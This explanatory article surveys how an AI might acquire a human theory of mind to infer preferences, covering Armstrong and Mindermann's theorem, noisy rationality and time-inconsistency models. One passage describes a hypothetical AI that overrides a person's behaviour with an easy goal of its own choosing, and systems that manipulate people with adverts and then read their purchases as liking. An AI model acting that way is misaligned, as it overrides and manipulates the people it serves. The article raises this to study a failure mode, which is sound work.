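# Two ways to give an AI the human theory of mind: defining it explicitly or pointing to it in the human mind

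## What is a human theory of mind, and what are the two ways to give it to an AI?

When a man turns red in the face and shouts at someone, people nearby effortlessly judge that he is angry. They rarely disagree, and the man himself would usually confirm it. Such judgements rely on what psychologists and philosophers call theory of mind, the human capacity to attribute beliefs, wants, feelings and mistakes to other people and to oneself. An AI that is to act on what people want needs a similar capacity, because people seldom state their wants in full and often act against them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on the problem at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has argued that an AI cannot learn this capacity just by watching people, so its builders have to supply it. They can define it explicitly by writing down how humans judge one another's mental states, or they can point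 to the part of the human mind that makes these judgements and have the AI copy or consult it.

Armstrong gives some everyday examples in *Humans interpreting humans*. A drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. A friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Nearly everyone accepts these statements, usually including the person they describe. The first example matters most for what follows because it is about how well someone pursues their aims, whatever those aims are. Armstrong argues that people agree because they evolved the same type of mental machinery for assessing each other, and they tend to assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. Judgements still vary between cultures and individuals, and one person may judge the same case differently on different days.

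### Where the term comes from

The term "theory of mind" goes back to a study of chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if they attribute mental states to themselves and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They thought purpose or intention was the state that humans attribute most widely.

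Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to get bananas. In the first three tapes, the bananas hung too high, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that blocked the actor's reach. In the last, heavy cement blocks also held the box down. They stopped each tape near its end and offered Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff favored the explanation that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They granted that this experiment could not rule out two other explanations. Sarah might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. They called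 the second explanation empathy and noted that it still involves attributing a purpose to the actor, which makes it a theory of mind limited to motives.

Psychologists and philosophers still dispute how humans work out what others think and will do. On one account, the theory-theory, people have tacit knowledge of rules that connect circumstances, mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example that someone who desires an outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will decide on that action, other things being equal. On the rival account, people use their own minds to simulate other people's. A chess player predicting her opponent's next move imagines being in the opponent's position, applies her own decision-making to the opponent's aims and beliefs, and attributes the resulting decision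 to the opponent. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can work it out from the aeroplane's specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it. People who simulate others don't need to build a model, because their own minds serve as one.

The two sides of this dispute correspond roughly to the two options for AI builders. If people rely on tacit rules, builders could write those rules down, but someone would have to discover them first because people are mostly unaware of them. If people simulate, the obvious thing to copy is the machinery they simulate with, though some rules may still be necessary. Daniel Dennett objected to the simulation account that a person who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind learns nothing unless he knows some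 physics, and that pretending to have another person's beliefs may be no different.

### Policy, reward function, planner

Armstrong's argument relies on a few terms from the study of artificial agents. One example that can illustrate them is a woman who buys an expensive exercise bicycle, rides it twice and then dries her laundry on it.

Her *policy* is a full description of what she would do in every situation. A *reward function* represents her preferences formally by giving each outcome or action a number, which is higher the more she likes it. A *planner* is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy, and it accounts for both her good sense and her foolishness. A perfect planner would always pick the actions that bring the most reward over time, but people forget, procrastinate and misjudge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the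 preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as p(R) = π, where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer R from behaviour. Its usual methods do this by assuming a planner, typically one that chooses the best action apart from random slips.

With a real person, both R and p are hidden. The woman may want to be fit and plan badly, or she may enjoy buying things, have no interest in fitness and plan very well. Both pairs produce the bicycle and the laundry. Observing her conduct elsewhere would not settle which pair is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a perfectly known policy does not determine the reward function.

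Choosing between the pairs requires something else. A *normative assumption* links behaviour or brain states to preferences, such as "when people say they regret a choice, they usually mean it", and can't be deduced from observation. *Labelled information* is data with an interpretation attached, such as a purchase record marked "this was a mistake" or a photograph of a face marked "this person is happy". Labels bring normative assumptions into a learning system case by case. The person labelling the data uses her own theory of mind and may never have put those assumptions into words.

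### Predicting people and interpreting them

Events can confirm or refute a prediction about what the woman will do with her bicycle, but saying what she wanted from it is a different task. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the extreme case of an AI that knows the human's policy perfectly. It can already predict everything she will do, so watching her would teach it nothing more, but it still has no basis for calling the purchase a mistake.

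People confuse predicting behaviour with interpreting it because in ordinary life they do both at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), theory-theorists generally take the main job of everyday psychology to be prediction and explanation, and treat attributing wants as the means to it. An observer sees the behaviour, infers a want and uses it to predict what will happen next. When the prediction comes true, he concludes that he had the want right. But prediction may not require inferring a want. The "reinterpretation hypothesis" in *Chimpanzee minds* holds that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already sort and reason about behaviour, and that humans later added a second system which describes the same behaviour in mental terms. On that hypothesis, an ape could predict much of what a human predicts without attributing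 a want to anyone. Premack and Woodruff interpret their own evidence differently, so the hypothesis is not settled, but it shows that skill at predicting behaviour is weak evidence of skill at interpreting it.

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* contains a thought experiment with three versions, in which the behaviour stays the same but its interpretation changes. The first version is anchoring, a well-known bias in which people who have just heard a low, irrelevant number offer less for a product than people who have heard a high one. In the second, the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, and the insulted buyers offer less. In the third, the buyers also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first pattern a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between.

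A system that forecasts prices needs only the size of each effect. A system that buys on someone's behalf must also distinguish the effects it should correct from those it should respect, and no amount of price data can settle which are which. One of Armstrong's readers observed that a person might simply enjoy being anchored and be glad to pay for it. Humans dismiss this idea because they know what sort of thing other humans care about. An AI needs a human theory of mind for the second task, because it has to identify what people want and where they go wrong.

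### How Armstrong put the choice

Armstrong described the two options in an online exchange with a reader, who had objected that a perfect simulation of his brain must contain his preferences, since he knows what they are. Armstrong answered that preferences are an interpretation of a system, and that the facts about the system do not determine the interpretation. People still agree a good deal when they label one another's behaviour ("this person is happy", "she failed to get what she was after"), because they share a theory of mind. To give an AI access to that theory, he wrote, people must define it explicitly or point to where it resides in the human mind, and most likely they will mix the two. All of these approaches require labelled information. Access to the inside of the brain would probably reduce the amount needed, because people could then label its parts by function, for example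 as a pleasure centre or a region that helps to retrieve information.

Armstrong made this remark in a few sentences of a discussion, and did not explain there what the mixture would contain, how many labels it would take, or how anyone would know they had pointed to the right place.

Armstrong and Mindermann ended their paper by asking how people can read each other's preferences if behaviour does not reveal them. They concluded that humans must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. In 2018 Armstrong suggested that researchers could extract these assumptions from humans and build them into the learning system, instead of deriving the right ones from first principles. A critic asked why extracting people's assumptions about preferences should be easier than extracting the preferences themselves. Armstrong conceded that it was no easier, but maintained that both problems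 were solvable.

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 aimed to combine a person's many conflicting preferences into one utility function, a single scale on which an AI could rank outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring while humans supply the assumptions and definitions. The first premise of Armstrong's condensed version is that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. He argued that people use theirs by instinct and cannot easily spell it out, so an AI's builders will have to give it one deliberately. He also proposed a definition based on how people internally model the value of hypothetical actions and events. This already draws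 on both routes, since the definition is explicit but refers to something in the human mind. The later comment separates and names the two routes.

### One judgement by each route

Suppose the AI is to arrive at the verdict that the woman with the exercise bicycle regrets buying it.

On the explicit route, someone writes a rule. For example, if a person bought an item freely, later says or shows that she is unhappy with the choice, and has no reason to pretend, then the AI should count the purchase as a mistake and not infer from it that she values owning the item. Every phrase in the rule needs its own definition. If she groans about the bicycle at a party, she may be joking, and if she praises it in front of the sister who paid half, she may just be polite. Armstrong tried a simpler rule, that expressions of regret carry true information about reward, and judged it right only in some contexts.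 In his toy case, a person says she is happy after one gift and unhappy after another. Even with the rule, the formal model allowed for a person who does everything backwards, who wanted the first gift, wanted to lie about it, and failed to lie.

On the pointing route, the builders identify the process in an observer's mind that turns the sight of the woman, the bicycle and the laundry into "she regrets buying it", and they set the AI to return the verdict that process would return. Armstrong calls this process an *empathy module*. The builders don't have to write a rule for regret or know how the module weighs a groan against a joke. They do have to distinguish it from other processes in the same mind, such as the one that predicts she will sell the bicycle by summer or the one that composes a tactful remark about it. They also still rely on the normative assumption, which Armstrong spells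 out in *Humans interpreting humans*, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality.

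## Why can an AI not learn this capacity by watching people?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in a 2018 NeurIPS paper that an AI cannot work out what people want just by watching them. If it could, its builders would need neither route. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every policy fits many combinations of planner and reward function, and that some absurd combinations are always close to the simplest. They also argued, without a full proof, that the combination people would find plausible is more complicated than these, and most of the later dispute is about that claim.

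### Every policy fits every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI has perfect knowledge of a person's policy and of how the world responds to her actions. They call a pair (p, R) *compatible* with the policy π when p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π from R. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the policy alone rules out no reward function. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can conclude what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

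Suppose a woman chooses between tea and coffee, between the bus and a bicycle, and between a book and television. For each decision, one reward bit records which option she wants, and one flag records whether she mistakenly picks the other. There are 2³ = 8 possible policies but 2⁶ = 64 combinations of reward bits and flags, so each policy fits 8 combinations.

Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea, the bus over the bicycle, and television over a book. She may want all three things she chose, or she may want the three alternatives and have made a mistake every time. She may also want coffee, the bicycle and television, and have made a mistake only about transport. Her choices fit all eight possible sets of wants, each with a different pattern of mistakes, so an AI can't learn anything about her wants from her choices alone. If it assumes that she makes a mistake one time in ten, it can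 be 73% confident (0.9³) that she wants all three things she chose. But her choices give it no reason to assume one in ten rather than nine in ten. A label such as "the bus was a mistake" would give the AI information about her mistakes that her choices don't contain.

An AI that acts on her behalf without this knowledge can do a lot of damage. The usual measure is *regret*, the gap between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in a similar setting:

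max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. In the example, suppose she gets one point for each decision that goes the way she wants. An AI that tosses coins to decide for her loses 1.5 points out of 3 on average, whatever she wants. An AI that copies her own choices may lose nothing or all three points.

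### Simplicity does not pick out the plausible pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An AI could apply this rule, known as Occam's razor, to planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person.

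| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the woman with the exercise bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy picks, 0 for anything else | She wanted to buy it, ride it exactly twice and dry her laundry on it |
| Fully anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy picks, 0 for anything else | She disliked each of these things and did them for that reason |
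| Indifferent | Produces the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing and did all of it anyway |

The proof that these pairs are simple starts from the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. Adding an instruction that applies the pair's planner to its reward function makes the program output the policy π. Further instructions turn π into a reward function that gives 1 to the actions π picks and 0 to the rest, and attach a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The result is the fully rational pair. If the added instructions take up at most c bits, the shortest program for this pair is at most c bits longer than the one for the simplest pair. Similar steps produce the other two pairs.

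Another pair, (−p, −R), reverses the plausible pair (p, R). The planner −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Therefore, if a plausible account of a person fits her policy, an account on which she wants the exact opposite also fits it, with almost the same complexity. An AI that adopted the reversed account would try to bring about what she most wants to avoid.

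Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the plausible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because proving it would require a formal definition of "plausible", which would nearly solve the whole problem. They give three informal reasons for the conjecture. First, a plausible pair must contain a lot of detail. For anchoring alone, it has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number sways each person in each situation, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of a famous gambling puzzle changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

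### The information argument

Armstrong later made the case more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her full policy does, so nobody can derive them from the policy without adding normative assumptions. In the three-decision example, the policy contains three bits and the wants and errors contain six, so the assumptions have to supply the other three.

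One reader doubted this because human behaviour also contains a lot of information, much of it irrelevant to what people want. Armstrong answered that the assumption that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

Another critic found a more serious gap. Every program that generates a policy contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies one way of generating it, but that doesn't make the program longer than necessary. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may be one that represents her as wanting certain things and pursuing them imperfectly. The degenerate pairs, which start from the finished policy, would then be slightly longer than the plausible pair, and applying Occam's razor would give the right answer.

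Armstrong replied with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture and a blank page, while another unpacks into the same picture and a second, complicated picture. The second file must be larger unless there is a simple way to compute the second picture from the first. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the complicated one for the facts about where the person goes wrong. The critic objected that Armstrong was assuming no such simple way exists, which was the point in dispute. Armstrong accepted that one might exist, but took the failure to find it so far as evidence against it, which seems reasonable but isn't a proof.

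Even if the critic is right, the reversed pair remains. He argued that Occam's razor handles such reversals in every other field, because a search finds a theory before it finds the same theory with two cancelling minus signs. In physics, choosing the reversed version would hardly matter, since both versions make the same predictions. But an AI that took its goals from the reversed version would do the opposite of what it should.

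### One known algorithm, three plausible rewards

A natural response is to give the AI more than people's behaviour. In *humans have no values*, Armstrong describes an agent whose complete algorithm is public. It can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider controls a third button, X. The agent presses B(0) until someone presses X, then presses B(1) until someone presses X again, and so on until it shuts down.

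Armstrong suggests three natural interpretations of what this agent wants. If it wants to press B(0), X works like coercive brain surgery. If it wants to press B(1), X frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or it may enjoy whichever button it is currently pressing, in which case X changes which button it enjoys. The algorithm is consistent with all three interpretations and gives no reason to prefer one.

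One reader of the reposted version of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* asked why the three rewards in his example were more natural than a constant or the total number of presses. Another complained that he had simplified the problem until it became insoluble, because with a real organism one could check whether pressing X damaged it. The second complaint has some force, since a brain has far more structure than this agent, and that structure may suggest which interpretation to adopt. But treating damage as a sign that X has overridden the agent's wants is a normative assumption, and looking inside an agent helps only if we already make assumptions of that kind.

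Button X also has a practical counterpart. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can replace a person's ordinary behaviour with the pursuit of a new goal, chosen by the AI. The AI assigns only a small probability ε to the new goal really being hers. If it leaves her alone, it scores V, the value of her original wants. If it overrides her, it scores ε times the value of the new goal plus (1 − ε) times whatever value her original wants still get. Overriding her can score more than V if the AI picks a goal that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm to her original wants. A milder case is a system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from the resulting purchases that they like the products.

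### People infer each other's wants all the time

The most obvious objection is that humans do what the theorem seems to rule out. Armstrong accepts that they do, and explains it by the similarity of their empathy modules. If Harry and Jane both watch Kate, their modules produce similar results, so E_Harry(h) ≈ E_Jane(h), where E is a person's module and h is a record of Kate's ordinary behaviour. Kate gets roughly the same result when she applies her own module to her inner deliberations. Humans thus start with an assumption that the theorem's observer lacks.

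He explains successful prediction in the same way. People also have a prediction module, which uses the empathy module's output to forecast behaviour. The two evolved together, so they work well together. Accurate forecasts don't independently confirm that the empathy module attributes the right wants, because a reversed empathy module paired with a reversed prediction module would make the same forecasts.

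The explanation also accounts for why engineers already seem to get human judgements out of plain data. Armstrong's example is a team building a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on although they don't want to read the article. The programmers gather examples and adjust the system until its classifications look right to them. They use their own empathy modules at both steps, so the system learns from their judgements as well as the data. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but he expects such systems to do badly in unfamiliar situations, because the modules work reliably only in typical ones.

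Some of his readers thought a few common-sense constraints would be enough. One proposed that a person's actions should serve her supposed wants much better than random actions would, and that her planner should be quick to compute. Another participant asked whether an AI would have to infer that people want a terrible future if human activity is making that future more likely than random behaviour would. A third reader said he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this one observation was enough to discard the reversed reward functions.

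Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to exclude. But he argued that many others are simpler than the plausible one, and that anyone who keeps adding constraints until only the plausible one is left has in effect written it by hand. The reader replied that a general test rules out many bad candidates at once. Neither showed that a specific list of constraints works or fails, so the exchange leaves open how many assumptions an AI needs, though nothing in it suggests that an AI could do without any.

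What people say about themselves doesn't solve the problem either. Someone watching television may say that she would be exercising if she were more rational. Her remark is also behaviour, and the AI must decide whether she means it. If the AI assumed she was fully rational, it could explain the remark by concluding that she likes saying such things.

### Files on a disk

A computer's files are also an interpretation of its physical state. A complete simulation of the hardware could predict everything the machine does without using the concept of a file. One reader argued that by changing a few words in Armstrong's proof, he could prove that computers have no files, although everyone can find them. He proposed linking the idea to something observable, so that files are roughly what appears when someone opens the file viewer, and a person's values are roughly what her actions promote better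 than most alternatives would.

The comparison with files counts against the idea that preferences are unreal, but it supports Armstrong's claim about what an AI needs. Nobody could derive the linking assumption "files are what the viewer displays" from the voltages alone. Files are also the easier case because engineers designed both the storage format and the viewer, and can explain how they correspond. The nearest thing to a viewer for human preferences is another human's judgement, or the person's own. The reader's proposed link for values is weaker than his link for files. It excludes the fully anti-rational pair but easily admits the fully rational pair, because under that pair every action is the best one available.

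### Preferences as a stance

A reader called Veedrac accepted the mathematics but denied that it applied to physical people. He argued that a physical person who competently pursues good things seems much simpler than one who pursues bad things so incompetently that good things result. Armstrong had shown only that the corresponding functions are about equally simple.

Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that "this agent has these preferences" is a stance an observer takes towards the agent for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which someone predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The purpose of Armstrong's *preference stance* is instead to find out what a person wants so as to satisfy it, and a stance that predicts well may not help with that. People instinctively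 take the same preference stance towards one another, so it feels like plain observation. He compares this with explaining a thunderstorm by Thor's anger. The explanation comes easily to humans because they already have the machinery for imagining anger, but for a mind without that machinery it is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

Veedrac disagreed. He said that he prefers a happy, meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be wrong about the world. He compared a reward function to a temperature scale. One can assign numbers to temperatures in any order, even backwards, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong replied that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define using their empathy modules and self-reflection, and that this is enough. He said a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of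 preferences. Veedrac asked whether that would be true even of a superintelligent observer that fully understood conscious experience.

They disagree about whether an observer could discover that someone likes something without already having a human way of interpreting minds. The theorem cannot settle this because it deals with functions, not experience. But it does weaken Veedrac's original comparison. The competent seeker of good and the incompetent seeker of bad are two descriptions of the same brain, so the brain's physical simplicity cannot favour either one. If pleasure and agony are recognisable physical states, the AI might use them to choose between the descriptions, but someone would first have to tell it which states they are and that they bear on what people want.

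### How much depends on the constants and the language?

Doubts about constants affect only the claims about simplicity, because the theorem that every reward function fits every policy contains no constants. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft complained that it put no upper limit on its constant, so a degenerate pair could count as one of the simplest even if an enormous number of other pairs were simpler. The reviewer expected the central claim to survive anyway, and raised the paper's score after reading the response. The published version still gives no number. It requires a programming language in which the constant is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

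The size of the gap matters because a simplicity rule typically halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the plausible pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer, the AI would choose correctly, even though everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved about the degenerate pairs would still be true. Their argument that these pairs are a problem therefore depends on the conjecture that the plausible pair is much more complex. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because a program that searches for the lowest number is no longer than one that searches for the highest.

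A program's complexity also depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language the plausible pair could have the code "0" and every rival pair a very long one. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. But anyone who picked a language because it made human psychology short to describe would be building a human theory of mind into it. Armstrong has said that splitting behaviour into preferences and rationality is simple for someone who has that theory and complex for anyone who doesn't.

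Changing the measure of simplicity is of limited help. Armstrong and Mindermann tried measures that also count running time. The indifferent pair does just as well on these because its planner only has to run the policy. The other two also do just as well if planners can read the source code of reward functions. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but one can build new degenerate pairs that divide the complexity in any proportion. Rohin Shah, who introduced the repost of Armstrong's essay, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He took it only as a hint that machine-learning engineers' penalties on complicated models would fail as well.

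### What behaviour can identify once the planner is known

Since then, researchers have mostly fixed the planner in advance and inferred the reward from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work in economics and machine learning, and both fields assume that people choose actions that maximise expected reward. This assumption can work well. In the largest application known to Rawat and Rust, a team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Treating people as rational does little harm there because most people are fairly good at getting where they want to go, but it would do more harm in the exercise bicycle example.

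Even with a known planner, some ambiguity about the reward remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the standard case, in which the agent favours better actions but chooses with some randomness, and the observer knows how the world works and how much the agent discounts the future. Any function Φ that gives each situation s a number can be used to change the reward without changing the agent's behaviour, by adding Φ(s) − β × (the expected Φ of the next situation), where β is the discount factor. No amount of data on the agent's behaviour can therefore distinguish the original reward from the changed one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this happens because choices depend only on differences between the available actions. It also shows that all the rewards behind a given policy are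 related in this way, so researchers can select one by adding a convention. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the question to games and finds cases where the reward cannot be recovered, even assuming that some players are close to optimal.

This ambiguity is much milder than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where the planner is unknown and every reward function is possible. Once the planner is fixed, the possible rewards form a family with a known structure. None of these results narrows the range of rewards when the planner is unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under several popular models of behaviour, and concludes that removing all of it is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

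There is also reason to doubt the assumption that the AI knows the whole policy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can predict about an agent in new circumstances. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that the AI is competent and aims for the best outcome, and has seen the results of both treatments. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal models of the disease that fit all the earlier data but favour opposite treatments, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether an agent regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair.

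## How far can the human theory of mind be written down, and what do errors cost?

An AI that infers what people want from their behaviour has to assume something about how they choose. In the explicit approach, its builders write that assumption down. The simplest version in use is a single formula. Researchers have extended it to people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs, and have compared the results with ordinary human judgement. They have also studied how wrong the AI's conclusions become when the written assumption doesn't match how people choose.

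### One formula for human choice

The usual formula makes the probability of an action rise with the exponential of its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers call someone who follows this formula Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational.

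Suppose friends offer a smoker ten cigarettes and she accepts nine. With only two options, the formula gives

β × (value of accepting − value of declining) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Her choices determine only this product. If β is 1, accepting is worth 2.2 more than declining. If β is 22, the difference is 0.1, and if β is 0.1, it is 22. An observer therefore can't tell from her choices whether she has a weak preference and acts on it consistently or a strong preference and acts on it carelessly.

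Her other choices help a little. If she also picks coffee over tea three times in four, the product for coffee is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the same β applies to both decisions, she prefers smoking to abstaining twice as strongly as she prefers coffee to tea. The overall scale of her preferences is still unknown, which matters if an AI has to weigh them against someone else's.

The product is also 2.2 if β is −1 and the difference is −2.2, which would mean she dislikes smoking. Users of the formula rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption.

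If β is positive, nine acceptances out of ten must mean that she prefers smoking to not smoking, which is wrong if she is trying to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives such a smoker as an example of someone whose behaviour a model could predict well without identifying what they value.

### Adding temptation

A common way to describe such a person is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a future outcome by 1 + k × delay, where k measures how strongly the person discounts the future. Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker a pleasure worth 1 immediately and a harm worth 2 ten days later, and k is 1 per day. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

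| When she decides | Pleasure | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cigarette in front of her | 1 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | +0.82 |
| Thirty days ahead | 1/31 ≈ 0.032 | 2/41 ≈ 0.049 | −0.017 |
| Ignoring delay altogether | 1 | 2 | −1 |

She smokes today, but if someone asks her about a cigarette thirty days from now, she prefers not to have it. Her preference flips when the cigarette is nine days away, because the pleasure and the harm are then both worth 0.1. Exponential discounting, the standard choice in reinforcement learning, can't produce this flip. It multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay, so delaying the pleasure and the harm by thirty days shrinks both in the same proportion.

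An AI would find this pattern hard to detect from choices alone. For her to accept nine cigarettes in ten when the total is 0.82, her β must be about 2.7. With the same β, she would choose the cigarette 49% of the time when deciding thirty days ahead, because the discounted values are so small. An observer would need thousands of advance decisions to tell this from a coin toss. Her remark that she wants to quit is far more useful, but the AI then needs a way to decide how seriously to take remarks.

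The discounting model also doesn't determine which of the three totals is her preference. Evans and colleagues use the undiscounted total. Most people would probably agree with them about smoking, but their choice is a normative assumption. Someone could argue that the woman enjoying her cigarette knows what she wants, and that last month's resolution was only something she felt she ought to say.

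### Walkers, cafés and donuts

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers people's wants, beliefs and weaknesses together from how they walk across a small grid to find a meal. The grid has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe but goes into a donut branch she passes. Preferring donuts or preferring the cafe wouldn't explain her route well, because the other donut branch was closer to where she started and she stopped before reaching the cafe. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts.

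Hyperbolic discounting can explain both routes. Evans and colleagues call Alice a *naive* planner because she doesn't foresee that the donuts will tempt her when she gets close. Beth is a *sophisticated* planner, who has the same weakness but predicts it and plans around it.

The model describes each possible walker by her beliefs about which shops are open, the value she places on each restaurant, her type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting), her discount strength and her level of random error. A program calculates how likely each possible walker would be to take the observed path, and gives more weight to those who fit it better. From Alice's path, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the Noodle Shop is closed and Beth may not know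 it, another possible explanation for her path is that she was heading there.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw walks suggesting that the walker liked the cafe best, then rated four explanations for each new walk. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model favoured those explanations too. In the third, 50 people saw one walker end up at the Donut Store twice and at the cafe once, and 54% of them concluded that she preferred the cafe. The model put the probability of that at 59%, while a model without time-inconsistency inferred that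 she preferred donuts.

The match between 54% and 59% is less impressive than it looks, partly because the human figure had a margin of error of 7 points and so is compatible with an even split. The two figures also measure different things. If all 50 judges had been 59% sure of the cafe and each had given their best guess, all 50 would have said the cafe. Still, the experiments give good evidence that people don't simply count visits, and that a fairly short program can reproduce the kinds of explanation they offer.

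Evans and colleagues used people's judgments as the standard, on the assumption that people are experts at reading each other's wants in simple, familiar situations. They named finding an alternative standard as a priority for further work. Until someone finds one, checking an explicit theory of mind will still depend on people's intuitive understanding of each other.

### How observers infer wants

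The same mathematics can describe the observer. *Bayesian theory of mind* is a formal model in which an observer assumes that other people act more or less rationally on their wants and beliefs, and reasons backwards from what they do:

P(wants | choices) ∝ P(choices | wants) × P(wants)

The last term is what the observer thought before seeing anything. The middle term usually comes from the exponential formula. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, stress that such models assume only that observers treat people as rational, not that people are rational. They describe an earlier model by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe in which an observer watches someone move part of the way towards one of several goals. The observer favours whichever goal would make the movement so far look efficient.

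*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Suppose he would take this can 90% of the time if he wanted anchovies and 10% of the time if he wanted tuna. An observer who knows nothing about Ben and starts at even odds ends up 90% sure that he wants anchovies. An observer who knows that he hates them, and starts at 5%, ends up only 32% sure and concludes that he probably made a mistake. This calculation lets her recognise mistakes only because she already knows something about Ben and about how often people misread labels.

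Bergen and colleagues tested whether people's inferences depend on how goods work together. They recruited 480 people online. In one scenario, John chooses a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four beach days and two cruise days. The next year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise, and participants say which he should take. Other scenarios used the same numbers for different goods. Bergen and colleagues wrote a separate value function for each type of relationship, where A and B are the quantities and α is a weight to infer:

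- Two brands of cherry soda can replace each other, so the value is αA + (1 − α)B.
- Bicycle wheels are useless without a frame, so the value is the smaller of αA and (1 − α)B.
- Beach days and cruise days work best in some mixture, but more of either still helps, so the value is A^α × B^(1−α).

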